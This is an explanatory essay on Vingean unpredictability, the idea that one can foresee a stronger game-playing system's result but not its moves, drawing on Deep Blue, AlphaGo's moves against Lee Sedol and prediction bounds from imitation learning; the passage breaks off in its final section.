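# Vingean unpredictability in narrow superhuman AI: predicting the result but not the moves

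## What does it mean to predict a system's success but not its moves?

Vingean unpredictability is the inability of a less capable observer to predict the individual choices of a more capable agent. It is usually paired with the claim that the same observer may still predict the outcome of those choices quite well. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine* (2007). Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its individual moves. If they could, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing those moves. They did know that it would try to win, because they had written the procedure it used to rank positions and choose moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the same point about the developers of IBM's quiz-show system Watson and the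 game-playing program AlphaZero.

You can know that a machine will try to win without knowing that it will win. Kasparov won the 1996 match against Deep Blue by 4 points to 2, as a reader notes in a comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue*. The programmers were as sure in 1996 as in 1997 that the machine would try to win, but confidence in the result also depended on the opponent.

### From a rejected story to a principle

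The idea is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee that surgeons have given human intelligence and linked by radio to a huge database. Vinge thought the important sequel would be about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. He once tried something similar and sent it to the magazine editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

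An author can say that a character is a genius, but the author still has to come up with the character's ideas. Vinge drew from this the sweeping conclusion that once minds greater than ours exist, we can no longer extrapolate the future or understand the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist of artificial intelligence, accepted the premise but rejected most of the conclusion. On three consecutive days in October 2008 he published the blog posts *Expected Creative Surprises*, *Belief in Intelligence* and *Aiming at the Target*, all of which use Kasparov as the stronger mind. In the first, he sets out the puzzle of how you can predict that an opponent will win when you can't guess their moves. In the second, he asks what a belief in someone's intelligence predicts, if not their actions. In the third, he describes the missing knowledge as a *preference ordering*, a ranking of outcomes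 from worse to better. The more capable you think an agent is, the more probability you should put on outcomes high in its ranking. These ideas later got their current names on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed.

*Vinge's principle* is the claim that, where perfect play is out of reach, a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the predictor has no machine aid, since anyone with a copy of Deep Blue's program can find its next move by running it. Yampolskiy argues for the principle by contradiction. *Vingean uncertainty* is the corresponding state of mind, in which the predictor is less sure of a capable system's next action but more sure of the result it will reach.

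### Two kinds of prediction

That last definition mixes two distinct quantities. *Action-level predictability* is how well an observer can predict which action a system will take. *Outcome-level predictability* is how well an observer can predict whether the system will reach a stated result.

Both a system's success and its moves can be predictable to a degree. Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak chess player, can still predict some things about Kasparov's next move. Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn. He will avoid a move that lets his opponent checkmate him if he can. He will also avoid exposing his queen to capture, though that prediction is much less reliable.

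One test of such guesses is *calibration*: of the moves to which a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance, about one in ten should happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If there are 37 legal moves, a forecaster can give each a probability of 1/37 and be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them will occur. That forecast still leaves log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, of uncertainty, the maximum for 37 options. A useful forecast must also have *discrimination*, meaning that it puts high probabilities on the moves that happen and low ones on the moves that don't. A weak player's forecasts of a strong player's moves can therefore be calibrated, but they can't discriminate well.

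Now suppose that Kasparov plays "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky does not play chess well enough to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's move in a given position, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of the result, where he puts more probability on the class of final positions that count as wins for Kasparov. That class is enormous and vague, but the belief still has content because a loss or a draw would count against it.

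*Belief in Intelligence* gives the everyday example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each junction, but you are confident that you will arrive. You can have this confidence without knowing where the journey began, as long as you believe that your friend wants you to make the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. Yudkowsky's earlier 2008 post *Optimization* uses a billiards shot as a contrast, because you would normally predict where the balls come to rest by following every collision.

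A *policy* is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A *narrow system* is one that people built for one kind of task and that has little ability outside it. Deep Blue was narrow because its policy covered only chess positions. A system is *superhuman* here if it is better than the best people by the task's own measure of success. Deep Blue was superhuman in this sense, or at least did better than the best player over six games in 1997.

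A *narrow task* is a task with limited scope, such as a game of chess. You could give it to a narrow system or to a *general agent*, a system that can pursue many kinds of goals through many kinds of actions, including tasks nobody built it for. An *AI service* is a system that delivers a bounded result for a defined task, using bounded time and resources. A service might contain either a narrow system or a general one, so you can't infer from a narrow task how many things the system could do.

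### The RandomBlue comparison

Yudkowsky's best argument that Vingean uncertainty is more than ordinary ignorance plus respect for the opponent is a thought experiment. In the 2008 version, he randomizes his own guesses about Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* retells it with Deep Blue and a player called RandomBlue.

On each turn of a chess game, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and a computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. The resulting player is RandomBlue, and its policy is your forecast of Deep Blue's moves.

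You must give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same chance of making any particular move, such as advancing a certain pawn. Yet you expect to lose badly to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. RandomBlue has no chess knowledge beyond your own, and it uses that knowledge poorly. You would play the best move you could see, whereas RandomBlue plays that move only as often as you thought Deep Blue would.

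Suppose there are a hundred positions in which Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen. You suspect that the sacrifice wins by some deep combination in about two of them, but you can't tell which two, so you give each sacrifice a 2 percent chance of being played. If you're right, Deep Blue sacrifices its queen twice, in the two positions where doing so wins. RandomBlue also sacrifices its queen about twice, but a random number generator picks the positions, and each time there is a 98 percent chance that it has simply lost a queen. Your forecast was the same for both players and well calibrated for both. When you see a sacrifice, though, you should be nearly certain that it is sound if Deep Blue made it, and only 2 percent confident if RandomBlue did.

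This is why a surprising move from Deep Blue is bad news for you, while one from RandomBlue is good news. Arbital gives the following reasoning. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if it estimates a higher chance of winning after *z* than after any other legal move. Suppose you expected *x* and thought *z* was weak, but Deep Blue plays *z*. Perhaps *x* was worse than you believed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because *z* also had to beat every other move. More likely, *z* is much better than you believed, possibly better than any move you had considered, so you should raise your estimate of Deep Blue's chances. RandomBlue doesn't compare moves, so when it plays *z*, you still have good reason to think the move is poor, and you should expect to win sooner.

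The effect compounds over a game. Suppose that on each turn you assign a 10 percent probability to moves that you think are blunders. Over forty turns, each player will make about four such moves, and RandomBlue has only about a 1.5 percent chance (0.9⁴⁰) of making none. Most of RandomBlue's will be real blunders, while most of Deep Blue's will be moves that you misjudged.

The randomized player can make dreadful moves, though one reader of the 2008 post objected that a well-calibrated forecaster would give such moves no weight. The forecaster gives a queen sacrifice a 2 percent chance because the move might be good, not because Deep Blue might play badly. The randomized player makes the sacrifice 2 percent of the time even when it is bad.

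A reasoner with unlimited computing power would be incoherent if it held identical beliefs about every move and opposite beliefs about the result. Such a reasoner would know which two of the hundred sacrifices work. It would be almost certain that Deep Blue would sacrifice in those two positions and almost certain that it wouldn't in the other ninety-eight, and a player that drew its moves from that forecast would play about as well as Deep Blue. Yudkowsky explains that he can hold both beliefs because he is "not logically omniscient". Real forecasters don't work out every consequence of the rules, nor do they multiply their guesses about single moves into a probability for every possible game. Their confidence in Deep Blue has to come from something other than their forecasts of its moves, such as its record or its design.

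The update after a surprise is therefore only as reliable as that prior confidence. Another reader pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random produces much the same pattern, except that you expect them to lose. You can't guess their moves, but you are confident of the result, and each bizarre move makes you more confident. If you know nothing about your opponent, it is hard to tell whether a strange move suggests strength or weakness.

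### Other reasons a system may be hard to predict

Many things are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to superior skill. Vingean unpredictability differs in what the observer would need to predict better, which is more skill at the task. In a board game, for example, the observer can see the whole board and knows the goal, and a strong enough player looking at the same position would find the same move.

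More skill does not help you predict deliberately random moves. You wrote RandomBlue's policy, so you already know it exactly, and becoming a grandmaster would not improve your forecast of its next move. Capable players also sometimes randomize on purpose, in games such as rock-paper-scissors where an opponent could exploit any pattern. An observer then can't predict their moves because of the randomness rather than the players' skill.

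Chaos in the environment defeats prediction through a shortage of measurement. In a pinball machine the uncertainty about the ball's position grows by a factor of about 5 at each bounce, according to AI Impacts, a research group, in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks off which the ball bounces. (The arithmetic works out: 5¹² is about 240 million, and 240 million atoms side by side measure a few centimetres.)

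The first objection to *Belief in Intelligence* also used pinball. A commenter wrote that nobody can predict the ball's path, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. A later commenter's reply seems right. If you have the probabilities for each bounce, you can work out from those alone that the ball will reach the bottom. But you can't work out that Kasparov will win from the probabilities for each of his moves, as the randomized player shows. You also need to know that he is trying to win.

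Another commenter gave the example of a thermostat. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. On this view, it isn't strange to know the result but not the actions, because control systems normally work that way. That seems correct, and it makes the airport drive somewhat less mysterious. But someone who learns the room's temperature can immediately tell whether the heating will be on, while a weak player who can see every piece on the board still can't tell where Deep Blue will move.

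Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as related to unexplainability but distinct from it, and a system can have one without the other. Deep Blue's programmers could explain how it searched through positions and scored them, but they could not foresee its choices. Conversely, engineers could train a neural network to play perfect tic-tac-toe, and most adults could roughly predict its moves even if nobody could interpret the network.

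Confidence that a capable system will succeed is always confidence that it will achieve some particular goal, so not knowing the goal is the only item here that prevents you from predicting the result. *Aiming at the Target* notes that if you don't know which colour Kasparov is playing, you can't say whether Black or White will win, however highly you rate him. This is not the same as expecting a draw.

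Inferior play can also be hard to predict. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) allows that a program could be less competent than a person overall and still surprise people, because it searches among options they have trouble handling. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* suggests that Kasparov would have more trouble predicting an amateur's moves than the amateur would have predicting his. Kasparov can be sure that the amateur will blunder without knowing when. Surprising moves alone are therefore poor evidence that a player is superior.

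### Where the principle does not apply

Vinge's principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. Anyone who has learned the basic strategy for tic-tac-toe already plays perfectly, so no machine can beat them or find a strong move they have missed. At most, they may be unsure which of several equally good squares the machine will take. The principle depends on how far the observer's play falls short of the best possible play.

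Yudkowsky adds that a small game guarantees this only while the machine's actions stay inside the game, since every computer also sits in a physical world with far more possibilities. In Go, by contrast, a player has more than 300 legal moves on each early turn, and nobody plays perfectly. That leaves room on the board itself for strong moves that experts do not expect, such as the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

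## How did AlphaGo come to play move 37?

DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, built AlphaGo to play Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates that a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences. Any program has to ignore nearly all of them. A program imitating people would have ignored move 37, so this section explains why AlphaGo considered it.

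### Two networks and a search

AlphaGo's *policy network* is a neural network that estimates how likely a strong human player is to choose each legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict human moves, with no reward for winning. The training data were 28.4 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. In positions it had not seen, the most accurate version predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time.

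The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, the team first made a copy of the policy network, had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it towards moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. The team then generated over 30 million games, mostly with this copy playing both sides, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the game's result from that position. Its output runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0 is an even game and 0.1 is a 55 percent chance of winning.

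In each training game, the move just before the recorded position was a legal move picked at random. The value network therefore had a lot of practice judging positions that follow moves no sensible person would make, which probably matters for move 37.

A *tree search* connects the two networks. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position, each following a line of play through positions the search has already examined until it reaches a new one. AlphaGo evaluates the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, in which a much faster and cruder policy plays the game to the end. A move's value, Q, is the average of these evaluations over all the simulations that included the move. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried in the most simulations.

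The team found that AlphaGo played better when its search took candidate moves from the original network, which imitates people, than from the improved copy. This was true even though the improved copy was the stronger player. They suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved copy concentrates on a single best one.

The policy network alone, without search, was rated 1,517 in the team's internal tournament. The full program on a single machine was rated 2,890, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79 percent of games. The policy network resembles RandomBlue, the player whose policy was somebody's forecast of Deep Blue's moves. A program that plays directly from a good forecast of strong players' moves is much weaker than one that uses the forecast only to decide which moves to search.

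### How an unlikely move gets a hearing

At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the move's *prior probability* from the policy network. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that took this particular move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves a person would be likely to play and shrinks as n grows. If the search has never tried a move, n stays at zero while √N keeps growing, so the move's score rises until the search has to try it, however small P is.

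Here is an illustrative example, with invented positions and values. Set c to 5. The favourite has a prior of 0.3 and a value of 0.1, and it receives 60 percent of the simulations. An unlikely move has a prior of 0.0001 and a starting value of 0. Ignore all the other moves. As long as the unlikely move remains untried, the scores are:

| Simulations so far | Score of the unlikely move | Score of the favourite |
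|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.179 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 50,000 | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The search first tries the unlikely move just before the 50,000th simulation. That visit halves the move's bonus, to about 0.056, and from then on the move needs a good value of its own. If the evaluation is 0, the search returns to the favourite and doesn't try the unlikely move again until about 180,000 simulations have gone by. If the evaluation is instead 0.2 and stays there as the search works through the opponent's replies, the unlikely move outscores the favourite every time. The favourite has about 30,000 visits by then, so after roughly 30,000 more simulations the unlikely move has more, and AlphaGo plays it.

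Fifty thousand simulations is a small number for this program. The rollout policy could play about 1,000 complete games per second from an empty board on each processor thread, and the single-machine version had 48 processors. Waiting for the neural networks would slow this down, but each side had two hours in a game against Lee.

The value c = 5 and the equal weighting of rollouts and value network come from the paper. They describe the version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, and the version that played Lee five months later may have used other settings. The result is also very sensitive to P. With a prior of 0.00001, the first visit would come after about 4.1 million simulations instead of 50,000. AlphaGo rescaled the policy network's probabilities before using them as priors, which can change very small probabilities a lot. So the example shows how the search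 can select a move like 37, but it isn't a reconstruction of what happened in Seoul.

### Game 2

Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles, and many experts had expected him to win the match. AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March 2016 and played black in the second on 10 March. Lee had left the table to smoke when Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who placed the program's stones, put down move 37.

The move was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. A shoulder hit against a stone on the third line from the edge is ordinary, but this one was on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. Conventional wisdom held that this gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

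In the documentary *AlphaGo*, as transcribed by Coconote, one commentator thought move 37 was a mistake. Another speaker said that humans would never play the move because it is bad, then added, "We don't know why." A third couldn't tell whether it was good or bad. According to the online magazine Inverse, the announcers thought Huang had put the stone on the wrong intersection. Lee came back and thought for more than 12 minutes, when a minute or two would have been normal.

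AlphaGo won the game. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported that Lee said at the press conference afterwards he had never felt ahead. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said at the same press conference that AlphaGo had played some surprising and beautiful moves "according to the commentators". He knew from the result that the program had played well, but he relied on professionals to identify the remarkable moves.

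Opinion of the move improved quickly. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016), the author of a Go program, wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that the shoulder hit made sense of an earlier exchange that had looked premature. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) called the move decisive and described it as incredible foresight, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

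In the film, a member of the team says during game 1 that the search looks at most 50 or 60 moves ahead. If the same was true in game 2, AlphaGo had not worked out the sequence in which the stone from move 37 eventually became useful. Its rollouts did run to the end of the game, but with crude play on both sides. It had an estimate that positions with a stone there tend to be good for Black. The estimate was apparently right, but AlphaGo had no hundred-move plan that it could have shown anyone.

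### One in 10,000

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". In the film, a member of the team explains that the number comes from AlphaGo itself. He checked what probability it gave the move, and the estimate matched the professionals' view that a human would almost never play there. The policy network makes this kind of estimate.

So the figure estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it, which could have been close to certain once the position was on the board. Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* says only that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which could mean either.

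If the network that produced the estimate was trained like the one in the 2016 paper, "a human" means a strong player on the KGS Go server, and Lee Sedol's rivals might have been somewhat more likely to find the move. Even so, the estimate is very low. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would play move 37 about thirty times as often as the network predicted a human would. The network had in effect learned that good players avoid such moves, which fits the speaker who knew that the move was bad but not why.

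A single figure like this can also make an event seem rarer than it is. Suppose that on each turn the network gives 200 of the legal moves a 1 in 10,000 chance each, or 2 percent in total. If the network is well calibrated, a human who makes 90 moves in a game will play one or two such moves on average, and most of them will be blunders or odd moves that nobody remembers. Move 37 is famous because it was both very unlikely for a human and good.

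### Would AlphaGo play it again?

If the 1 in 10,000 figure isn't AlphaGo's own probability of playing move 37, what was that probability? Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, distinguishes two versions of the question. In the first, DeepMind trains a new AlphaGo from scratch and shows it the same position. Bailey says move 37 would not be inevitable, because training involves chance at several stages, including which positions the networks see and which earlier version of itself AlphaGo plays against. That seems right, since a slightly different value network could easily rank two good moves in the opposite order.

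In the second version, the same trained program gets the same position again. Bailey again thinks that the move was not inevitable, partly because the search might never have sampled it. That reason doesn't match the published design, in which AlphaGo picks the highest-scoring move at each step within its search tree rather than drawing one at random. The growing bonus guarantees that it will try every legal move given enough time.

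The process is still partly random. The rollouts are random, and for each evaluation the program shows the network the board in a random one of eight orientations, which give slightly different answers. Forty search threads run in parallel, so small differences in timing change what each one finds when it chooses its next move. The match version also kept searching during the opponent's turn, so the time Lee spent on move 36 affected how many simulations AlphaGo had run before it played move 37. We can't tell from the design alone how far ahead the move was when the search ended. If it was far ahead of its rivals, none of this would matter much, but if it had only just overtaken the favourite, a rerun could well have gone the other way.

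A later program gives some evidence that move 37 was more than a lucky accident. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a short note from a game-review service, reports that the Go engine KataGo would have made one other exchange first (a move by one side and a reply by the other) and then played exactly the same move. This evidence comes from only one engine, but KataGo is a separate program from AlphaGo. Someone who used KataGo to forecast AlphaGo's 37th move would have been wrong about that turn, so whether the forecast counts as correct depends on whether the timing has to match as well as the move.

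### Game 4 and Lee's move 78

AlphaGo won the match by winning the third game too. In the fourth, on 13 March, it again played Black and held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then spent a good part of his remaining time on move 78, a white stone wedged between black stones in the centre of the board. According to a participant in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, had not anticipated the move.

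Google gave this move the same figure as move 37, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and this time a human did. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, so it was the stronger player on results, but Lee still played a move that AlphaGo's model of human play had nearly ruled out.

Silver and colleagues describe an informal game in which Fan Hui played a different move from the one AlphaGo's search had predicted. In his commentary afterwards, Fan said he preferred the predicted move. Lee's move 78 was also a surprise, but it created a problem that AlphaGo failed to solve.

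The search rule suggests why AlphaGo hadn't prepared for Lee's move. The policy network supplies prior probabilities for the opponent's moves as well as AlphaGo's own, so the search would have run few simulations of a reply with a prior near 1 in 10,000, just as it does for hundreds of pointless moves. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo still answered badly after Lee played the move, when it could search from the actual position.

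In posts during the game, which us-patent.info reprinted, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. The value network then put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70 percent, and this estimate stayed misleadingly high until about move 87, when it "dived". Anyone relying on it during those eight or so moves would have badly misjudged AlphaGo's chances.

Lee won when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) quotes Redmond calling move 78 brilliant and saying that it enabled Lee to win. But the move did not win by force. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. That supports Hassabis's account. AlphaGo lost because it replied badly to a difficult move that it could have survived.

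David Silver, the lead researcher, told the Korean technology site beSUCCESS that a program that learns by playing itself may have holes in its knowledge. He said it is hard to predict when and where they will appear, or to find them through internal testing alone. The team had watched AlphaGo play very many games before the match, mostly against programs and copies of itself, but it took an opponent as strong as Lee to expose this hole publicly.

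### Brilliant move or fault?

The reactions to AlphaGo's play in the middle of game 4 sound a lot like the reactions to move 37. In Coconote's transcript of the film, a commentator says of one of AlphaGo's replies that he isn't sure what it is trying to do. In the control room, somebody asks whether anything strange has happened to the system and is told that everything looks normal. A member of the team recalls wondering whether AlphaGo was becoming "delusional".

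In game 4, AlphaGo played several moves that looked wrong to the professionals and were wrong, three days after a move in game 2 had looked wrong to them and turned out to be excellent. Observers therefore had good reason to distrust their first impressions. Arbital's advice about Deep Blue, that a surprising move from a strong player is probably better than you think, would have served you well in game 2 but misled you for several moves in game 4. The advice is still good on average, given how rarely AlphaGo lost, but it doesn't help you tell whether a particular surprising move is excellent or a mistake.

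Knowing AlphaGo's objective helped explain some of its puzzling moves. After game 1, a professional had described its move 80 as slack. Kierulf wondered in *Four More Games* whether to trust that judgement, since AlphaGo might already have calculated that it was winning and been removing the remaining risk. During game 2, a member of the AlphaGo team gave viewers a similar, more general explanation. The program maximizes its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so a slow-looking move may indicate that it estimates its chances as high. This could explain a dull move in a good position, but it didn't help viewers judge whether move 37, a fifth-line shoulder hit, made winning more likely.

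People used later evidence to tell the good moves from the bad ones: the rest of the game, the value network's record, and stronger engines. The rest of the game wasn't always enough. In game 5, AlphaGo's move 48 looked to Redmond like a mistake similar to the one in game 4, but Google wrote in its log of the match that it "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won that game after 280 moves, but a player that strong can make a mistake and still win.

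## How strong is the argument that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one?

Several of AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol surprised the professionals watching. If Vinge's principle is right, a player stronger than its audience must sometimes surprise it in this way. Arbital's version of the argument for the principle, which also applied to Deep Blue's programmers, is that anyone who could predict all of a stronger player's moves could play just as well by making those moves.

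Yampolskiy turns this into a general proof by contradiction. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no such person exists.

The proof shows that a person could not predict *every* decision, which takes only one wrong prediction to establish. Yampolskiy accordingly concludes that predicting "precisely and consistently" is impossible, and he accepts that people may still do better than random guessing. The subtitle of the journal version, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", also limits the claim to predicting all actions.

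*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, lists this one as proven but not rigorously, and adds a query about the definition of "superhuman". It also notes that the proof doesn't exclude imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. For games, a simple calculation gives a minimum for how imperfect the predictions must be.

### How many misses the argument guarantees

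Suppose you are the weaker player. In each position, you name the move you think the stronger player will make, and a third player, the copycat, plays it. Unlike RandomBlue, the copycat always plays your single best guess. The copycat and the stronger player face the same opponents.

As long as your predictions are right, the copycat's game and the stronger player's game are identical, move for move. They separate at your first wrong prediction, or *miss*. If you predict a whole game correctly, the copycat gets the same result as the stronger player, so it can only do worse in games where you miss at least once. Therefore:

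gap in win probability ≤ probability of at least one miss in a game ≤ expected number of misses per game

The second inequality holds because every game with a miss adds at least one to the count.

You could also play the copycat's moves yourself, so if your own win probability is the best you can manage, the copycat's can't be higher. The gap between you and the stronger player is therefore no larger than the gap between the copycat and the stronger player, so the same limit applies to your gap.

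Suppose the stronger player wins 99.5 percent of its games against certain opponents, and you win 0.5 percent against the same opponents. The gap is 0.99, so the argument guarantees only that you make at least 0.99 wrong predictions per game on average. If the stronger player makes 100 moves in a game, the argument doesn't rule out that you could predict up to 99.01 percent of them, even though you lose almost every game you play.

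That would require the misses to be spread very evenly. You would miss once per game on average, and at least 99 percent of games would need a miss, so nearly every game would have exactly one. If each prediction instead had the same independent chance of being wrong, some games would have several misses and others none, so you would need about 4.5 misses per game on average before 99 percent of games had at least one. The table gives the highest possible accuracy in both cases.

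| Gap in win probability | Stronger player's moves per game | Highest accuracy, any pattern of misses | Highest accuracy, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.10 | 40 | 99.75% | 99.74% |

Nobody can improve the general bound without knowing more about the game. For example, a game could have 100 turns, with the right move obvious on 99 of them. On the remaining turn, which comes at a random point, the player has to solve a hard puzzle or lose immediately. If the stronger player always solves it and the weaker player never does, the weaker player loses every game despite being able to predict 99 percent of the stronger player's moves.

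### What the calculation assumes

The stronger player is *deterministic*, meaning it always makes the same move in the same situation. AlphaGo wasn't quite deterministic, because of its random rollouts and the timing of its search threads. The inequality still holds for a player that randomizes, but some of your wrong predictions then come from chance, and becoming a better player wouldn't remove them.

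Everyone faces the same opponents, who respond only to the moves on the board. The size of the gap depends on those opponents. Against beginners, you and Deep Blue might both win every game, so the gap would be zero and the argument wouldn't guarantee even one miss. It guarantees the most misses against opponents who nearly always beat you and nearly always lose to the stronger player.

You also have to make your predictions at playing speed. An analyst who needs a week to predict each of Deep Blue's moves could get them all right and still lose on time. The accuracy in the bound is your accuracy in the stronger player's own games. After a wrong prediction, the copycat may reach positions in which your predictions are hopeless, but the bound doesn't count those positions.

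The argument also depends on your being able to carry out the actions you predict. This is easy to overlook in board games because anyone can place a stone on a Go board, as Aja Huang did for AlphaGo. But a spectator who could predict a tennis champion's every shot would still be unable to hit them. Yampolskiy also relies on this assumption when he moves from predicting decisions to making the same ones.

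Yampolskiy next infers that an agent that makes the same decisions as another is equally smart. This depends on what "smart" means, which is presumably why the survey questions the definition. In chess the inference is hard to doubt, since the same moves against the same opponents give the same results. His proof is therefore stronger for a chess program than for the superintelligence he wrote it about.

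### The link to imitation learning

Researchers have studied the same relationship between copying errors and results in *imitation learning*, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions from examples. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a copy's errors can compound. After a mistake, the copy may face situations that the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to follow.

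*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the earlier paper's theorem. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the copy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation for a deterministic expert. If the copy errs independently with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case, it never recovers and incurs the maximum loss on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first error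 can occur, and the other from the number of steps over which the resulting losses can accumulate.

You can lose a chess game only once, so the loss doesn't grow with each move after a mistake, and the second factor of T disappears. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound, in which the copy's shortfall is at most R × H × the error rate, up to a constant factor, where H is the number of steps and R is the range of the total reward. For a win or a loss, R is 1, and H times the error rate is the expected number of misses, so this matches the bound for the copycat.

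None of these papers discusses Vinge's principle. We apply the inequality to it ourselves, in the opposite direction from usual. Imitation learning researchers want a low error rate to limit the shortfall, whereas we start from a large shortfall and ask how low the error rate could be.

### What a typical miss costs

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that accounts for how much harm a mistake does, and it explains why real predictors might miss much more than once per game. If the copycat plays the first k moves of a game and the stronger player plays the rest, then the stronger player plays the whole game when k = 0 and the copycat does when k = T. Raising k by one gives the copycat one more move, which can change the win probability only if the copycat would choose a different move there. The changes from k = 0 to k = T add up to the whole gap in win probability between the two players.

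So the gap is the expected number of misses multiplied by the average cost of a miss. The cost here is the drop in win probability if the stronger player takes over immediately after the wrong move. For a gap of 0.99 and an average cost of 0.05, the copycat must make about 20 misses per game. Over 100 moves that limits your accuracy to about 80 percent, instead of 99 percent. (This version counts misses in the copycat's own games, which may be easier or harder to predict than the stronger player's.)

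The number of misses therefore depends on how easily a strong player can recover from an inferior move. If one such move usually does little harm, it takes many to turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss. This seems to be fairly true of chess and Go, blunders aside, so weaker players probably miss far more often than the guaranteed minimum. But that conclusion depends on a fact about these games, and the actual rate has to be measured.

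### Equally good moves

Some wrong predictions about which move a player will choose don't affect the result. Arbital sets aside exact ties between moves because a deep search rarely gives two moves the same value. That's reasonable as a description of how Deep Blue chooses, but two moves with slightly different computed values can both be winning, and then the player wins with either one.

A player can be unpredictable without being any better than you are. Suppose that every position in a game has two equally good moves, and the other player picks one by some rule you don't know. If you guess which one they'll pick and play that move yourself, you'll guess right only about half the time, but you'll play exactly as well as they do.

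Two sets of slides from the University at Buffalo on comparing people's chess moves with computer engines' moves address the same problem. *Four Data Science Curveballs* distinguishes how often a player chose the engine's first-listed move from how often the player chose that move or one of equal value. The second rate is a more sensible measure of skill, because choosing the other of two equal moves is not a mistake.

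*Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* adds that matching an engine's move is much less significant when one move clearly stands out than when many are nearly equal. Most competent players would find the standout move. Matching the engine's choice among nearly equal moves is harder to explain unless the player has some special knowledge of which moves the engine tends to choose, but it doesn't require greater strength. The raw percentage of correct predictions combines both cases, so it is a poor guide to how much weaker the predictor is.

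### Running the program

A reader of Arbital's page on the principle objected that we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. The reader also doubted whether Deep Blue is really better than us at chess, since we can do whatever it does, only much more slowly. On that view, the principle applies to Deep Blue only if there is a time limit.

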